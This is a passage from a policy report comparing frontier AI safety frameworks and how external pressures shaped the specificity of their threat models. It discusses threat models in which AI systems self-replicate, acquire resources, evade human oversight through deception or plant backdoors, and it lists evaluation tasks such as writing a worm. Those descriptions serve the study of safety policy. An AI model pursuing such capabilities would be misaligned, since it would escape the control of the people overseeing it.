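# External pressures behind revisions of frontier AI safety frameworks, and how specific the published threat models became

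## The first safety frameworks and what makes a threat model specific

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that trains highly capable AI models states which severe dangers it watches for, how it will test its models for them, and what it will do if it finds that a model could cause them. Anthropic calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how these companies revise their frameworks, Zhu (2026) found that all three set thresholds of dangerous capability, promise tests to show whether a model has crossed one, and specify a consequence if it has.

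Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 government summit. By September 2026, Zhu had collected nine versions of Anthropic's framework, four of Google DeepMind's and two of OpenAI's.

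Since May 2024, outside pressure on frontier AI safety frameworks has come from four sources: the commitments that sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53, and scorecards in which independent organisations grade the frameworks. A developer (a company that trains frontier AI models and publishes, or ought to publish, a framework) can respond by adding pages and dangers without describing any single danger more exactly. Judging whether the descriptions became more exact, and separately whether outside pressure was the reason, requires knowing what the frameworks looked like before the pressure began.

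### Thresholds, threat models and uplift

A framework works as an if-then rule. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024), who had helped develop the idea the year before, writes that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. In the worked example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Under Y, the developer may release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot do this should neither release the model nor keep it. People who disagree about the danger can still accept the rule,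 because those who think the capability is decades away expect it to require little more than testing.

The "if" half of the rule is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes it from a risk threshold, which states in numbers what likelihood or severity of harm is unacceptable. Developers can test a model for an ability, but nobody has a test that gives the yearly probability of an engineered pandemic, which partly explains why the early frameworks are based on capabilities.

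Choosing the ability requires a threat model, which is an account of how a model could lead to severe harm, including who acts, how the model helps them, what steps they take and what damage results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes threat models as "plausible pathways" to catastrophic harm in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A threat scenario is one concrete course of events within a threat model. For example, "terrorists use a model to make a biological weapon" is a threat model in outline. One scenario within it is a small group with one biology graduate growing a particular known pathogen with the model's step-by-step advice.

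Most threat models depend on uplift, the extra help a model gives someone compared with the tools they already have. Karnofsky describes an experiment that would measure it. Researchers would recruit determined, reasonably talented people with some time and money but no deep expertise, and tell them to produce and release a particular weapon. One group would have the model, search engines and textbooks, and a control group would have the same resources without the model. If the first group succeeded fairly often and did better than the control group, the model would have crossed the threshold. No one can run this experiment, so developers approximate it. They can set laboratory tasks with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties, or have a human expert answer questions by chat in place of the model, to learn which steps people get stuck on. Most often they ask the model exam-style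 questions. A model that fails an easy exam is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be close.

### The three frameworks that came before Seoul

The idea of a safety framework took shape at METR, then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed what a good policy should cover: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Under limits, it asked for the "specific observations" that would indicate further scaling was unsafe, so specificity was part of the design from the beginning.

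Anthropic (2023) had put version 1.0 of its policy into effect a week earlier, on 19 September, after taking advice from ARC Evals. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could reach level 3 by crossing either a misuse threshold or an autonomy threshold. The misuse threshold applied if access to the model would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm". This wording covered both biological weapons and cyberattacks; Anthropic intended to work out threat models for biology first and for other fields afterwards.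 The autonomy threshold was a "50% aggregate success rate" on a list of tasks that resemble early steps towards a model copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic promised that before training a level 3 model it would harden its security so that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights. It also promised not to release such a model until world-class experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

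OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December, divided risk more finely. It graded four categories (cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, or CBRN; persuasion; and model autonomy) as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and gave a reason for every grade. OpenAI would release only models that scored Medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only those that scored High or below. For CBRN, a model was High if it "enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector" or if it helped "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" (such as an introductory undergraduate biology course) to create a threat. For cybersecurity, High meant that a model with tools could, without human help, develop working demonstrations of "high-value exploits against hardened targets", or could carry out a whole operation when given a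 detailed strategy. For autonomy, High meant that a model could do open-ended machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards a model improving itself, while the ability to "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" counted as Critical.

These definitions have more parts than Anthropic's misuse sentence, and the reasons given beside them make the thinking easier to follow. But the tests were incomplete. In a sample scorecard, OpenAI outlined experiments, such as one testing whether undergraduates write better instructions for making a biological agent with a model and a search engine than with the search engine alone, and printed "X%" in place of results and cut-offs. It called its estimates of the thresholds speculative.

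Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. The framework set seven thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. To find them, Google DeepMind identified the main paths by which a model could cause harm in a field, then defined the level as the smallest set of abilities a model needs to follow them. One biological level was "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats", and the other concerned experts who develop novel ones. The cybersecurity levels were "fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks" on poorly defended organisations, and enabling an amateur to carry out severe attacks such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure. The autonomy level was the ability to acquire resources and use them to run further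 copies of the model "on hardware it rents". The last two levels concerned AI that speeds up AI research, and one of them specified a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress.

Karnofsky noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had tied particular protections to particular thresholds, while Google DeepMind had listed possible protections and would choose among them case by case. Google DeepMind planned to link protections to thresholds in a later version and named "greater precision in risk modeling" as work still to do.

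In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) compared passages from all three frameworks and judged that they "leave a lot of room for interpretation" about how to test for the capabilities they describe. None of the companies had explained how it arrived at its thresholds. Karnofsky did not fault them for this, because thorough research could have taken years and vague thresholds do little damage while models are weak. A model that fails easy tests is below the threshold on almost any reading of it. Vagueness matters more as models improve, because someone then has to design a hard test with little guidance from the text. Companies soon faced this problem. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons.

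### What governments asked for in 2023

In July 2023, before the first frameworks appeared, the White House secured voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. METR pointed out that these included a promise to test models for self-replication. Anthropic wrote that its level 2 safeguards overlapped substantially with these commitments, and OpenAI presented its framework as one way of meeting them.

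The British request was more specific about what the policies should cover. In September 2023, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom was to host at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The request covered nine areas, beginning with "responsible capability scaling", the government's term for the if-then approach. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a press release of 27 October, names six companies that replied: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The UK Government also lists Inflection on a separate page of replies.

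On the same day, the UK Government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what good policies might contain. It suggested that developers set thresholds in advance, link them to dangerous capabilities, commit to particular protections at each one and prepare to pause if the protections were not ready. Each threshold should come with "specific, testable observations", so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. No other government document that year came as close to demanding specific threat models, though officials said explicitly that the guide was not binding.

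### Six elements of a specific threat model

Specificity here means how many elements of a threat model a developer states precisely enough for an outsider to derive a test from them. In an appendix to version 1.0 of its framework, Anthropic described the work ahead as identifying the actors, their goals, the type of attack, the vulnerability, the methods and targets, and the likelihood and consequence. This report leaves out likelihood, which developers almost never publish, groups the remaining items, and adds the comparison and measurement that any test needs. The resulting six elements are the actor, the help the model gives, the steps from that help to the damage, the size of the harm, the baseline for comparison, and a result that a test could show.

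Karnofsky's proposed threshold for basic chemical and biological weapons is a good example of a threat model that specifies most of these elements. The actor has a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep relevant expertise. The AI model advises as effectively as a human expert would. The harm could reach trillions of dollars, by analogy with COVID-19. The baseline is a control group with the same resources but no AI model, and the test is a set of safe laboratory tasks as hard as the real ones. Only the steps lack detail, since the threshold specifies just that the person produces the weapon and releases it.

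Version 1.0 of Anthropic's safety framework contains a vague threshold and a precise one for the same safety level, so the two can be compared without differences in company, date or consequences.

| Element | Misuse threshold | Autonomy threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Non-state attackers, such as terrorist or hacker groups; no skill level or budget | The model itself, with no human stepping in to stop it |
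| Help from the model | Spreads capabilities, lowers costs or opens new methods; no amounts | Does all the work, on tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours |
| Steps | None | Gathers resources, finds its way around computer systems, plans, avoids shutdown |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | No separate account |
| Baseline | Search engines and textbooks, leaving out other advanced AI systems | A human expert's working time |
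| Test result | None | Success on at least half the tasks; one success in ten tries is enough for each |

The misuse threshold clearly defines the harm and the baseline, but only partly defines how large the increase in risk must be. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline so that a developer could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. But the threshold uses the word "substantially" for the increase, which leaves room for disagreement. Two biosecurity experts could run the same experiment, find that a model raised novices' success rate from 5 to 9 percent, and disagree about whether Anthropic had to act.

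The autonomy threshold leaves much less to argue about. Anthropic listed five sample tasks with their prompts and marking rules, and set a budget of about $1,000 in computing costs per attempt. A model crosses the threshold if it succeeds at least once in ten tries on half of the tasks, which means three of the five. An outsider can calculate how cautious this rule is. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, of succeeding at least once in ten tries. If that held for all five tasks independently, the model would cross the threshold about 77 percent of the time. The rule therefore triggers early, as Anthropic intended, because it reasoned that someone could easily improve a model that succeeds one time in ten.

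In setting its autonomy threshold, Anthropic wrote that a level 3 model would probably be unable to persist in the real world, but it did not explain how a model that could persist would go on to kill people or wreck an economy. A framework can therefore have an exact test and an incomplete threat model, which is a reason to score the elements separately instead of asking whether the framework contains numbers.

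### Where precision narrows the view

More specific thresholds are not always safer. Anthropic's five sample tasks were to build a copy of Anthropic's API that steals users' access keys, write a worm that spreads to poorly secured machines, plant a hidden behaviour in an open-source language model, break into a server through a database flaw, and add a feature to a web-programming library. All five are done at a command line. A model that could keep itself running by persuading people to host it and pay its bills might fail three of them and stay below the threshold, even though it had the ability the threshold was meant to catch. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and did not expect its tests to be comprehensive.

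British officials made the same point in general terms. They doubted that any set of testable observations would detect all the identified risks reliably enough, and advised developers to also weigh expert forecasts and unexpected findings from open-ended exploration. OpenAI addressed this problem with a category for "unknown unknowns" and a standing process for finding dangers that the other four categories had missed. The category is sensible even though it scores zero on all six elements.

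Publishing the steps by which a novice could make a biological weapon may help the novice. Anthropic withheld its first biological threat work and said it would share what was useful and safe with relevant parties. When a published biological threat model omits these steps, readers often cannot tell whether the developer was being prudent or had not done the work. The same omission is harder to excuse in a cyber or autonomy threat model.

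A revision can therefore make a framework more specific but less protective by replacing a broad danger with one exact scenario. It can also add new dangers that are as vague as the old ones. Telling these cases apart requires both scoring the elements and counting the threat models.

### Crediting a change to a pressure

When a developer publishes a more specific threat model a few months after a government asks for one, the request may be the cause, but so may better research, a more capable model that made the change necessary, or a competitor's text that was easy to copy. Four checks help to distinguish these causes: whether the written request or rule called for the change, whether the change came after it, whether the developer cites the pressure as a reason, and whether developers not subject to the pressure made the same change. No single check is conclusive. Companies have reasons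 to credit a regulator they want to please, and a change can come after a law without being caused by it. The comparison with other developers is the most informative check but also the hardest to carry out, because the large developers usually face the same pressures.

The British government's 2023 guide asked for testable thresholds, but it could not have influenced Anthropic's policy, which came out more than five weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* repeats answers from a letter of 5 October, when version 1.0 of the policy was already public. Less direct influence is possible. The policy said that Anthropic's commitments were in the spirit of ARC Evals' work and of emerging proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. In its reply to the government on *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the government's advocacy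 and attributed the policy's publication to its own belief that such protocols are key to managing the risks.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks after the British guide. OpenAI had already announced in its update for the summit that it would track cyber, CBRN, persuasion and autonomous replication risks, almost the same categories as in its December framework. In that framework, OpenAI mentioned the White House commitments and other organisations' responsible scaling policies but not the guide. Google DeepMind cited the guide in a footnote, alongside METR, Anthropic and OpenAI.

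Every large developer of the day received some version of the British request, so the best available comparison is with the companies that replied without producing a framework. Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft all replied, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counts only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having released detailed policies before Seoul. All three had a connection to METR. Anthropic and Google DeepMind thanked it for its help, and OpenAI linked to its page on responsible scaling. That shared source explains their common if-then structure better than the British request does. The guide had called for testable observations, but OpenAI's cut-offs were still "X%" in December, and in May Google DeepMind promised tests with a "pass" condition that it had not yet defined.

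## The Seoul commitments and the frameworks published by February 2025

In May 2024 the British government asked developers for safety policies again, this time jointly with South Korea and with a deadline. On 21 May, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the two governments announced that sixteen companies had each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the sixteen were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had frameworks,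 so the other thirteen had yet to publish their first.

### What the signatories promised

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is a voluntary agreement with eight numbered paragraphs, of which only paragraph II bears on threat models. In that paragraph, the companies undertake to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless mitigated, and to check how close their models are to crossing them. They should explain how they chose each threshold and give "specific examples of situations" in which a model would pose intolerable risk. Elsewhere the companies promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, to plan safeguards, and not to develop or release a model if they cannot bring its risks below the thresholds.

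A note to the text lets a company define a threshold by what the model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or something else, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed it. A list of benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test questions or tasks), a yearly probability of disaster, and a sentence describing a dangerous ability would all qualify.

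Of the six elements of a specific threat model, the companies promised to specify only a result that a test could show. They did not have to name an actor, describe the steps from the model's help to the damage, put a figure on the harm or choose a baseline. The request for examples comes closest to requiring threat scenarios, but a company could satisfy it with "a model that helps terrorists make nerve gas". A company could also keep its examples private if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

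The companies' agreement does not list specific dangers either. On 22 May, 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate statement that named some. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* reports that they agreed a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight through deception or by copying itself. The companies did not sign that statement, and their own agreement did not require them to cover either danger.

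### Who published, and when

The French summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Meta published its framework on 3 February, and Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its own on 4 February. The link that METR gives for G42's framework contains a timestamp for 6 February. xAI dated its draft 10 February, and Cohere announced its framework on 11 February. Microsoft dated its first version only February 2025. The name of Amazon's file ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which suggests a last edit on 9 February, the day before the summit. NVIDIA had published its framework by the time METR updated its survey of frameworks in March.

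NVIDIA had only one weekend to prepare under the agreement. MLex (2025) reported on Friday, 7 February, that the British government had just added NVIDIA, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI as signatories.

When Meta published its framework, Zach Stein-Perlman predicted in *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that several more would follow within a week as companies "try to look like they're meeting" the Seoul commitments.

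Of the thirteen original signatories without a framework, seven had published one by March 2025. Naver published its framework in 2024, and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI followed around the time of the French summit. IBM summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu among the signatories that published nothing, along with MiniMax and 01.AI, which signed later. Inflection's absence is the oddest, because its co-founder Reid Hoffman had said in the Seoul press release that he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the French summit.

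### Meta's corporate network scenario

Meta announced its framework in *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) as the fulfilment of its Seoul commitment, and it was the only company in the February wave to publish a set of threat scenarios. Meta (2025) starts from the harm and works backwards to the capabilities that could cause it, whereas other developers start from capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes Meta's approach as a newer alternative to the more common capability thresholds. Meta lists six catastrophic outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three in chemical and biological weapons, and divides them into eight threat scenarios. Each scenario has examples of "enabling capabilities", the abilities a model would need to carry it out. Meta includes an outcome only if it can trace a causal path to it, the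 harm would be devastating, nobody can achieve it with existing tools, and its effects would be immediate or irreversible.

In the first cybersecurity outcome, a model breaks into the well-protected network of a large company without human help. The network is fully patched and requires more than a password to log in. The model finds sensitive data, gains higher access rights, moves from machine to machine and copies the data out, in order to hold the company to ransom or steal its most valuable intellectual property. The attack costs "significantly less" than the same service on the black market, takes little time, or both. The enabling capability is solving complex capture-the-flag challenges as reliably as a professional. In these exercises, a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.

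Meta states some of the six elements well here. The model carries out the whole attack, the steps are named, and the black-market price serves as a baseline. An outsider could build a patched test network, let a model attack it, and compare the computing cost with what a criminal would charge, but would have to guess at the rest. Meta writes that its scenarios distinguish skilled from unskilled actors, and the biological ones do, but this one specifies no actor. Meta also gives no number for "significantly less" or for the success rate. The largest gap is in the harm. Meta defines a catastrophic outcome as large-scale, devastating harm to humanity, but the scenario ends with one company robbed or held to ransom, and Meta doesn't explain how the harm would extend to thousands of companies.

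Some of these gaps are deliberate. Meta withheld the detailed steps of each scenario because it had not settled how to balance transparency against security. It also wrote that evaluation science could not yet supply fixed numbers, so a panel of experts and senior managers would judge each case.

How much the scenarios restrain Meta depends on the phrase "uniquely enable". A model reaches the critical threshold, at which Meta stops development, only if it would uniquely enable a scenario, meaning that the scenario would not happen without that particular model. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objects that this is unclear when another company's model, or a small team of human experts, could do the same. It also criticises the condition that a model must have all the enabling capabilities. Meta reasons that a scenario fails if any capability is missing. But a human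 attacker may be able to supply the missing capability, in which case a model that helps with the one hard step is enough.

The control group in Meta's uplift studies may use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, whereas Anthropic's 2023 baseline excluded rival models. Under Meta's rule, each capable model a competitor releases makes it harder for Meta's next model to count as dangerous.

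Under Meta's framework, if a model carries out a scenario in testing, the company pauses development and looks for remaining barriers to the catastrophe. If it finds one, it writes a new scenario around that barrier, and the model can move down to the high threshold, where release is still forbidden but development may continue. Such a revision would make the framework both more specific and more permissive.

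### Benchmarks at xAI and known harms at Cohere

xAI (2025) built its draft around tests. It chose six benchmarks, four on biology and two on hacking, and gave each a cut-off, but every cut-off reads "X%" followed by an example. For the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions by expert virologists about practical laboratory work, the example is 15 percent. Virologists average 22.1 percent on it, and the best language models had reached 35.4 percent by January 2025.

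On four of the six benchmarks, an existing model had already exceeded xAI's example threshold. The thresholds therefore make sense only as limits on the finished product, with its refusals and filters switched on. This fits xAI's statement that its safeguards are adequate only if its Grok model's scores stay within the thresholds. A low score would show that ordinary users cannot get the knowledge out of the model, but not what a thief could do with the weights after removing the safeguards.

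xAI's draft has the clearest statement of harm among the February frameworks: more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. But it names no actor and describes no steps between a benchmark answer and those deaths, so it does not explain why a model that scores 16 percent in virology is more dangerous than one that scores 14. Its plans for loss of control also rely on benchmark cut-offs without describing how harm would follow. One example is that a model should lie less than half the time on a benchmark that pressures it to lie.

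xAI applied the draft only to models it had not yet begun to develop, and promised an update within three months. On 20 February xAI reissued it with the same placeholders, and the next version that xAI published is dated 20 August.

Cohere (2025), which sells language models to businesses, declined to set thresholds for catastrophic risks. Its announcement described the company as "not focused on speculative risks", and Cohere argues in the framework that studies of such risks often lack "clear theoretical threat models". It says that research on biological weapons considers only access to information, not the rest of the path to an attack, and does not systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet.

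These complaints concern two of the six elements, the steps and the baseline. The complaint about steps is a fair criticism of the published frameworks, since hardly any of them describe the steps. The complaint about the baseline is weaker, because Amazon's thresholds, published the same month, count only help that goes beyond internet search, and Meta's uplift studies have a control group. A missing threat model also doesn't show that a danger is small, and Cohere could have responded by writing one.

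The examples Cohere published in its place are quite specific. In one of the four, a model summarises job applications for managers, the summaries discriminate, and applicants lose jobs; Cohere rates both the likelihood and the severity as high. The others concern insecure code, malware and child abuse material. Before launching a model, Cohere requires tests to show no significant regression from earlier models. This requirement can catch a model that has become more biased, but not one that has become better at helping someone make a weapon, because Cohere does not test for that.

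### Thresholds for biological weapons compared

Most of the remaining frameworks list broad categories of risk and set a capability threshold for each. Amazon covers CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covers CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and "advanced autonomy". In its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft defined advanced autonomy as completing expert-level tasks, including AI research, without help. G42 monitors biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. NVIDIA lists cyber offence, CBRN, persuasion and manipulation, and unlawful discrimination at scale, and grades a model by its capabilities, intended use and autonomy.

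Nearly every developer covers biological weapons, so the thresholds for them allow the fairest comparison. The table shows which of the six elements appear in the wording of each threshold, most of which METR quotes in its March 2025 survey. The table leaves out Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA because METR found no capability thresholds in their frameworks. It includes two earlier texts, Magic's policy and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy.

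| Developer | Actor | Help from the model | Steps | Size of harm | Baseline | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | Non-expert | Expert-level guidance | None | A "viable pandemic agent" | None | Promised |
| Anthropic | Basic science background, funding, up to a year | "Significantly assist" | None | None | Online resources of 2023 | None |
| Meta | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Know-how for complex laboratory work | Two, without details | "Medium-impact" weapon | Existing tools, AI models included | PhD-level knowledge, no score |
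| Google DeepMind | Low-resourced | Significant help with scientific protocols | None | Mass casualty event | No generative AI | Promised |
| G42 | Introductory biology only | Detailed advice, automation | None | None | None | None |
| xAI | None | Instructions, removing bottlenecks | None | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion | None | Benchmarks with example scores |
| Microsoft | Science-educated person, or PhD-level expert | "Meaningful uplift" | None | None | Public information, implied | None |
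| Amazon | Non-expert | Expert-level interactive instruction | None | None | Public research and tools | None |

All developers except xAI describe an attacker, usually a person with some scientific education and no special training. Developers had also become better at stating a baseline. The column for steps is almost empty, though for biology this may be out of caution, and no developer had specified a test result. Anthropic describes the attacker in the most detail but, unlike xAI, puts no number on the harm. Meta has an entry in every column, but few are exact.

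The table also shows that Amazon's threshold is more specific than the label "broad category" suggests. A model crosses it by giving a non-expert enough interactive instruction to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon, beyond what public research and tools offer. An outsider could start designing an uplift study from that definition. Microsoft's grades are harder to use because a tester has to decide whether the uplift is "meaningful" at each of several skill levels. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as flexible while the science is still developing.

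### Google DeepMind's second version

Only Google DeepMind, among the companies in the February wave, had an earlier framework to compare. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 both have seven critical capability levels, but the levels differ. The company removed the level for a model that acquires resources and runs copies of itself. It also merged two biological levels into one for CBRN weapons, which eliminated the separate level for experts who develop novel threats. It added two levels for deceptive alignment, its term for the risk that a model deliberately undermines human control.

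The levels that survived became easier to test in one respect, because they now have dated baselines. The cyber level for severe attacks requires a model to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more compared with the AI tools of 2024. A level for AI research refers to progress faster than in 2020 to 2024, with a doubling as the example. These dates keep the baseline from rising as models improve. But the cyber level no longer includes the amateur attacker of version 1.0, so it is more specific about the baseline and measurement but less specific about the actor.

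The levels for deceptive alignment are much vaguer. A model reaches the lower level when its reasoning and stealth abilities mean that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control. Any test would have to show that the model could not do this, and the framework does not describe what such a model would do or what harm would follow. The company called this part exploratory.

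In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind attributed the changes to work with outside experts and its experience applying the framework to Gemini 2.0. It mentioned Seoul only as an important step towards common standards. Removing the self-copying level fits this explanation better than one based on outside pressure, because ministers in Seoul had named autonomous replication as a possible severe risk nine months earlier. Google DeepMind explained in a footnote that the new section on misalignment covered most of the danger from self-copying. It kept "greater precision in risk modeling" on its list of future work, and published a later version in September 2025.

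### How far the commitments explain the frameworks

There is strong evidence that the Seoul commitments led companies to write these frameworks. The companies had promised a framework by a certain date, and most of those that published one did so within days of it. Meta and Cohere cited the commitment. Growing capabilities would not explain this timing, since companies with models of such different strength are unlikely to have discovered the same need within the same two weeks. The comparison with 2023 also supports this. Of the four companies that had replied to the British request without a framework, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft produced one after signing a promise with a deadline, and only Inflection did not.

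The Seoul commitments explain the frameworks' content much less well. Every signatory had agreed to the same sentence about "specific examples of situations", but only Meta responded with scenarios. It justified them on other grounds, arguing that thresholds tied to outcomes last longer because outcomes stay the same while capabilities change. Naver signed in May 2024, and its framework names loss of control and misuse, such as biochemical weapons, without capability thresholds. Magic published its policy before it signed anything, yet its cybersecurity example describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. No signatory's cyber threshold that February specified an attacker's budget and schedule. Two companies cannot settle the matter, but this is the opposite of what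 one would expect if signing had made threat models more specific.

Other companies' frameworks resemble ones that competitors had already published. Microsoft grades risk as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI had since 2023, and its high and critical levels for CBRN weapons follow OpenAI's closely, including the "highly dangerous novel threat" that an expert might develop. Its high level for cyberattacks includes "novel zero-day exploit chains" and complex malware, terms that Anthropic had already used for the cyber abilities it was watching. (A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about.) G42's attacker with introductory biology knowledge resembles OpenAI's undergraduate. A competitor's published threshold was the quickest starting point for a company with a deadline and no threat modelling team.

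Advice and business interests explain much of the rest. Amazon thanked METR for feedback in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, as did Google DeepMind in its own framework, and both companies wrote thresholds of the kind METR had recommended since 2023. Cohere thanked the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which have other priorities. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had named disinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns on the day he signed in Seoul, so its 2025 framework follows a view that Cohere already held. Meta releases the weights of its models and cannot recall them, and a rule that restricts only what a model uniquely makes possible gives such a company the most room to continue doing so.

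The frameworks could differ this much because the Seoul text let each company choose its own kind of threshold and appointed nobody to judge the result. METR's count of published frameworks includes both Cohere's list of business harms and Meta's eight scenarios. In December 2025, METR still counted twelve frameworks from twenty signatories.

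## Revisions between April and September 2025

OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind each replaced their framework between April and September 2025, with no outside deadline to meet. The Seoul deadline had passed, the final EU Code of Practice appeared only in July, and California enacted SB 53 a week after the last of the three revisions. Comparing the old and new wording therefore shows how developers changed their threat models before any regulator could enforce them.

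### OpenAI's second version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of the document, is dated 15 April. It begins with a filter that the 2023 version lacked. OpenAI now tracks a capability closely only if the risk meets five criteria:

- It is plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path to severe harm.
- It is measurable with tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
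- It is severe.
- It is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using older tools, such as those of 2021.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to undo it.

In a footnote, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing these criteria, and all except measurability closely match conditions Meta published in February.

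OpenAI also defined severity more precisely. Its 2023 version referred to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of "many individuals". Version 2 keeps the dollar figure but specifies thousands of deaths or grave injuries instead of "many individuals".

In 2023 OpenAI had described the most persuasive model it could imagine as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". In 2025 it excluded persuasion, writing that these risks did not fit its criteria and that it would deal with them through its usage rules, which ban political manipulation, and by investigating misuse. Fortune ran Goldman and Kahn (2025), *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, under a headline saying the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI pointed to its definition of severe harm but did not explain why a weapon for controlling nation-states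 would fall short of it. A slow corruption of elections would more obviously fail the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to undo, but that requirement has little to do with how bad the outcome would be.

OpenAI moved two other dangers to a new list of "Research Categories", which have no thresholds. One is nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI argued nobody can study fully without classified information. The other is a model that copies itself and acquires resources, which had counted as Critical in 2023. OpenAI now considered its threat models for this too immature. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which compares twelve frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that OpenAI also dropped its standing process for finding unknown dangers.

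OpenAI kept the High and Critical thresholds and deleted Low and Medium, because the lower two had played no part in its decisions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, writes that every new model was at least Low, nearly every good one was Medium, and everyone agreed that OpenAI could release Medium models. But he also writes that the lower levels had let outsiders place a model on a scale before it became dangerous. The deletion also removed one of the framework's few numbers, since a model could previously reach Medium in cybersecurity by, for example, more than halving the time that key hacking tasks take.

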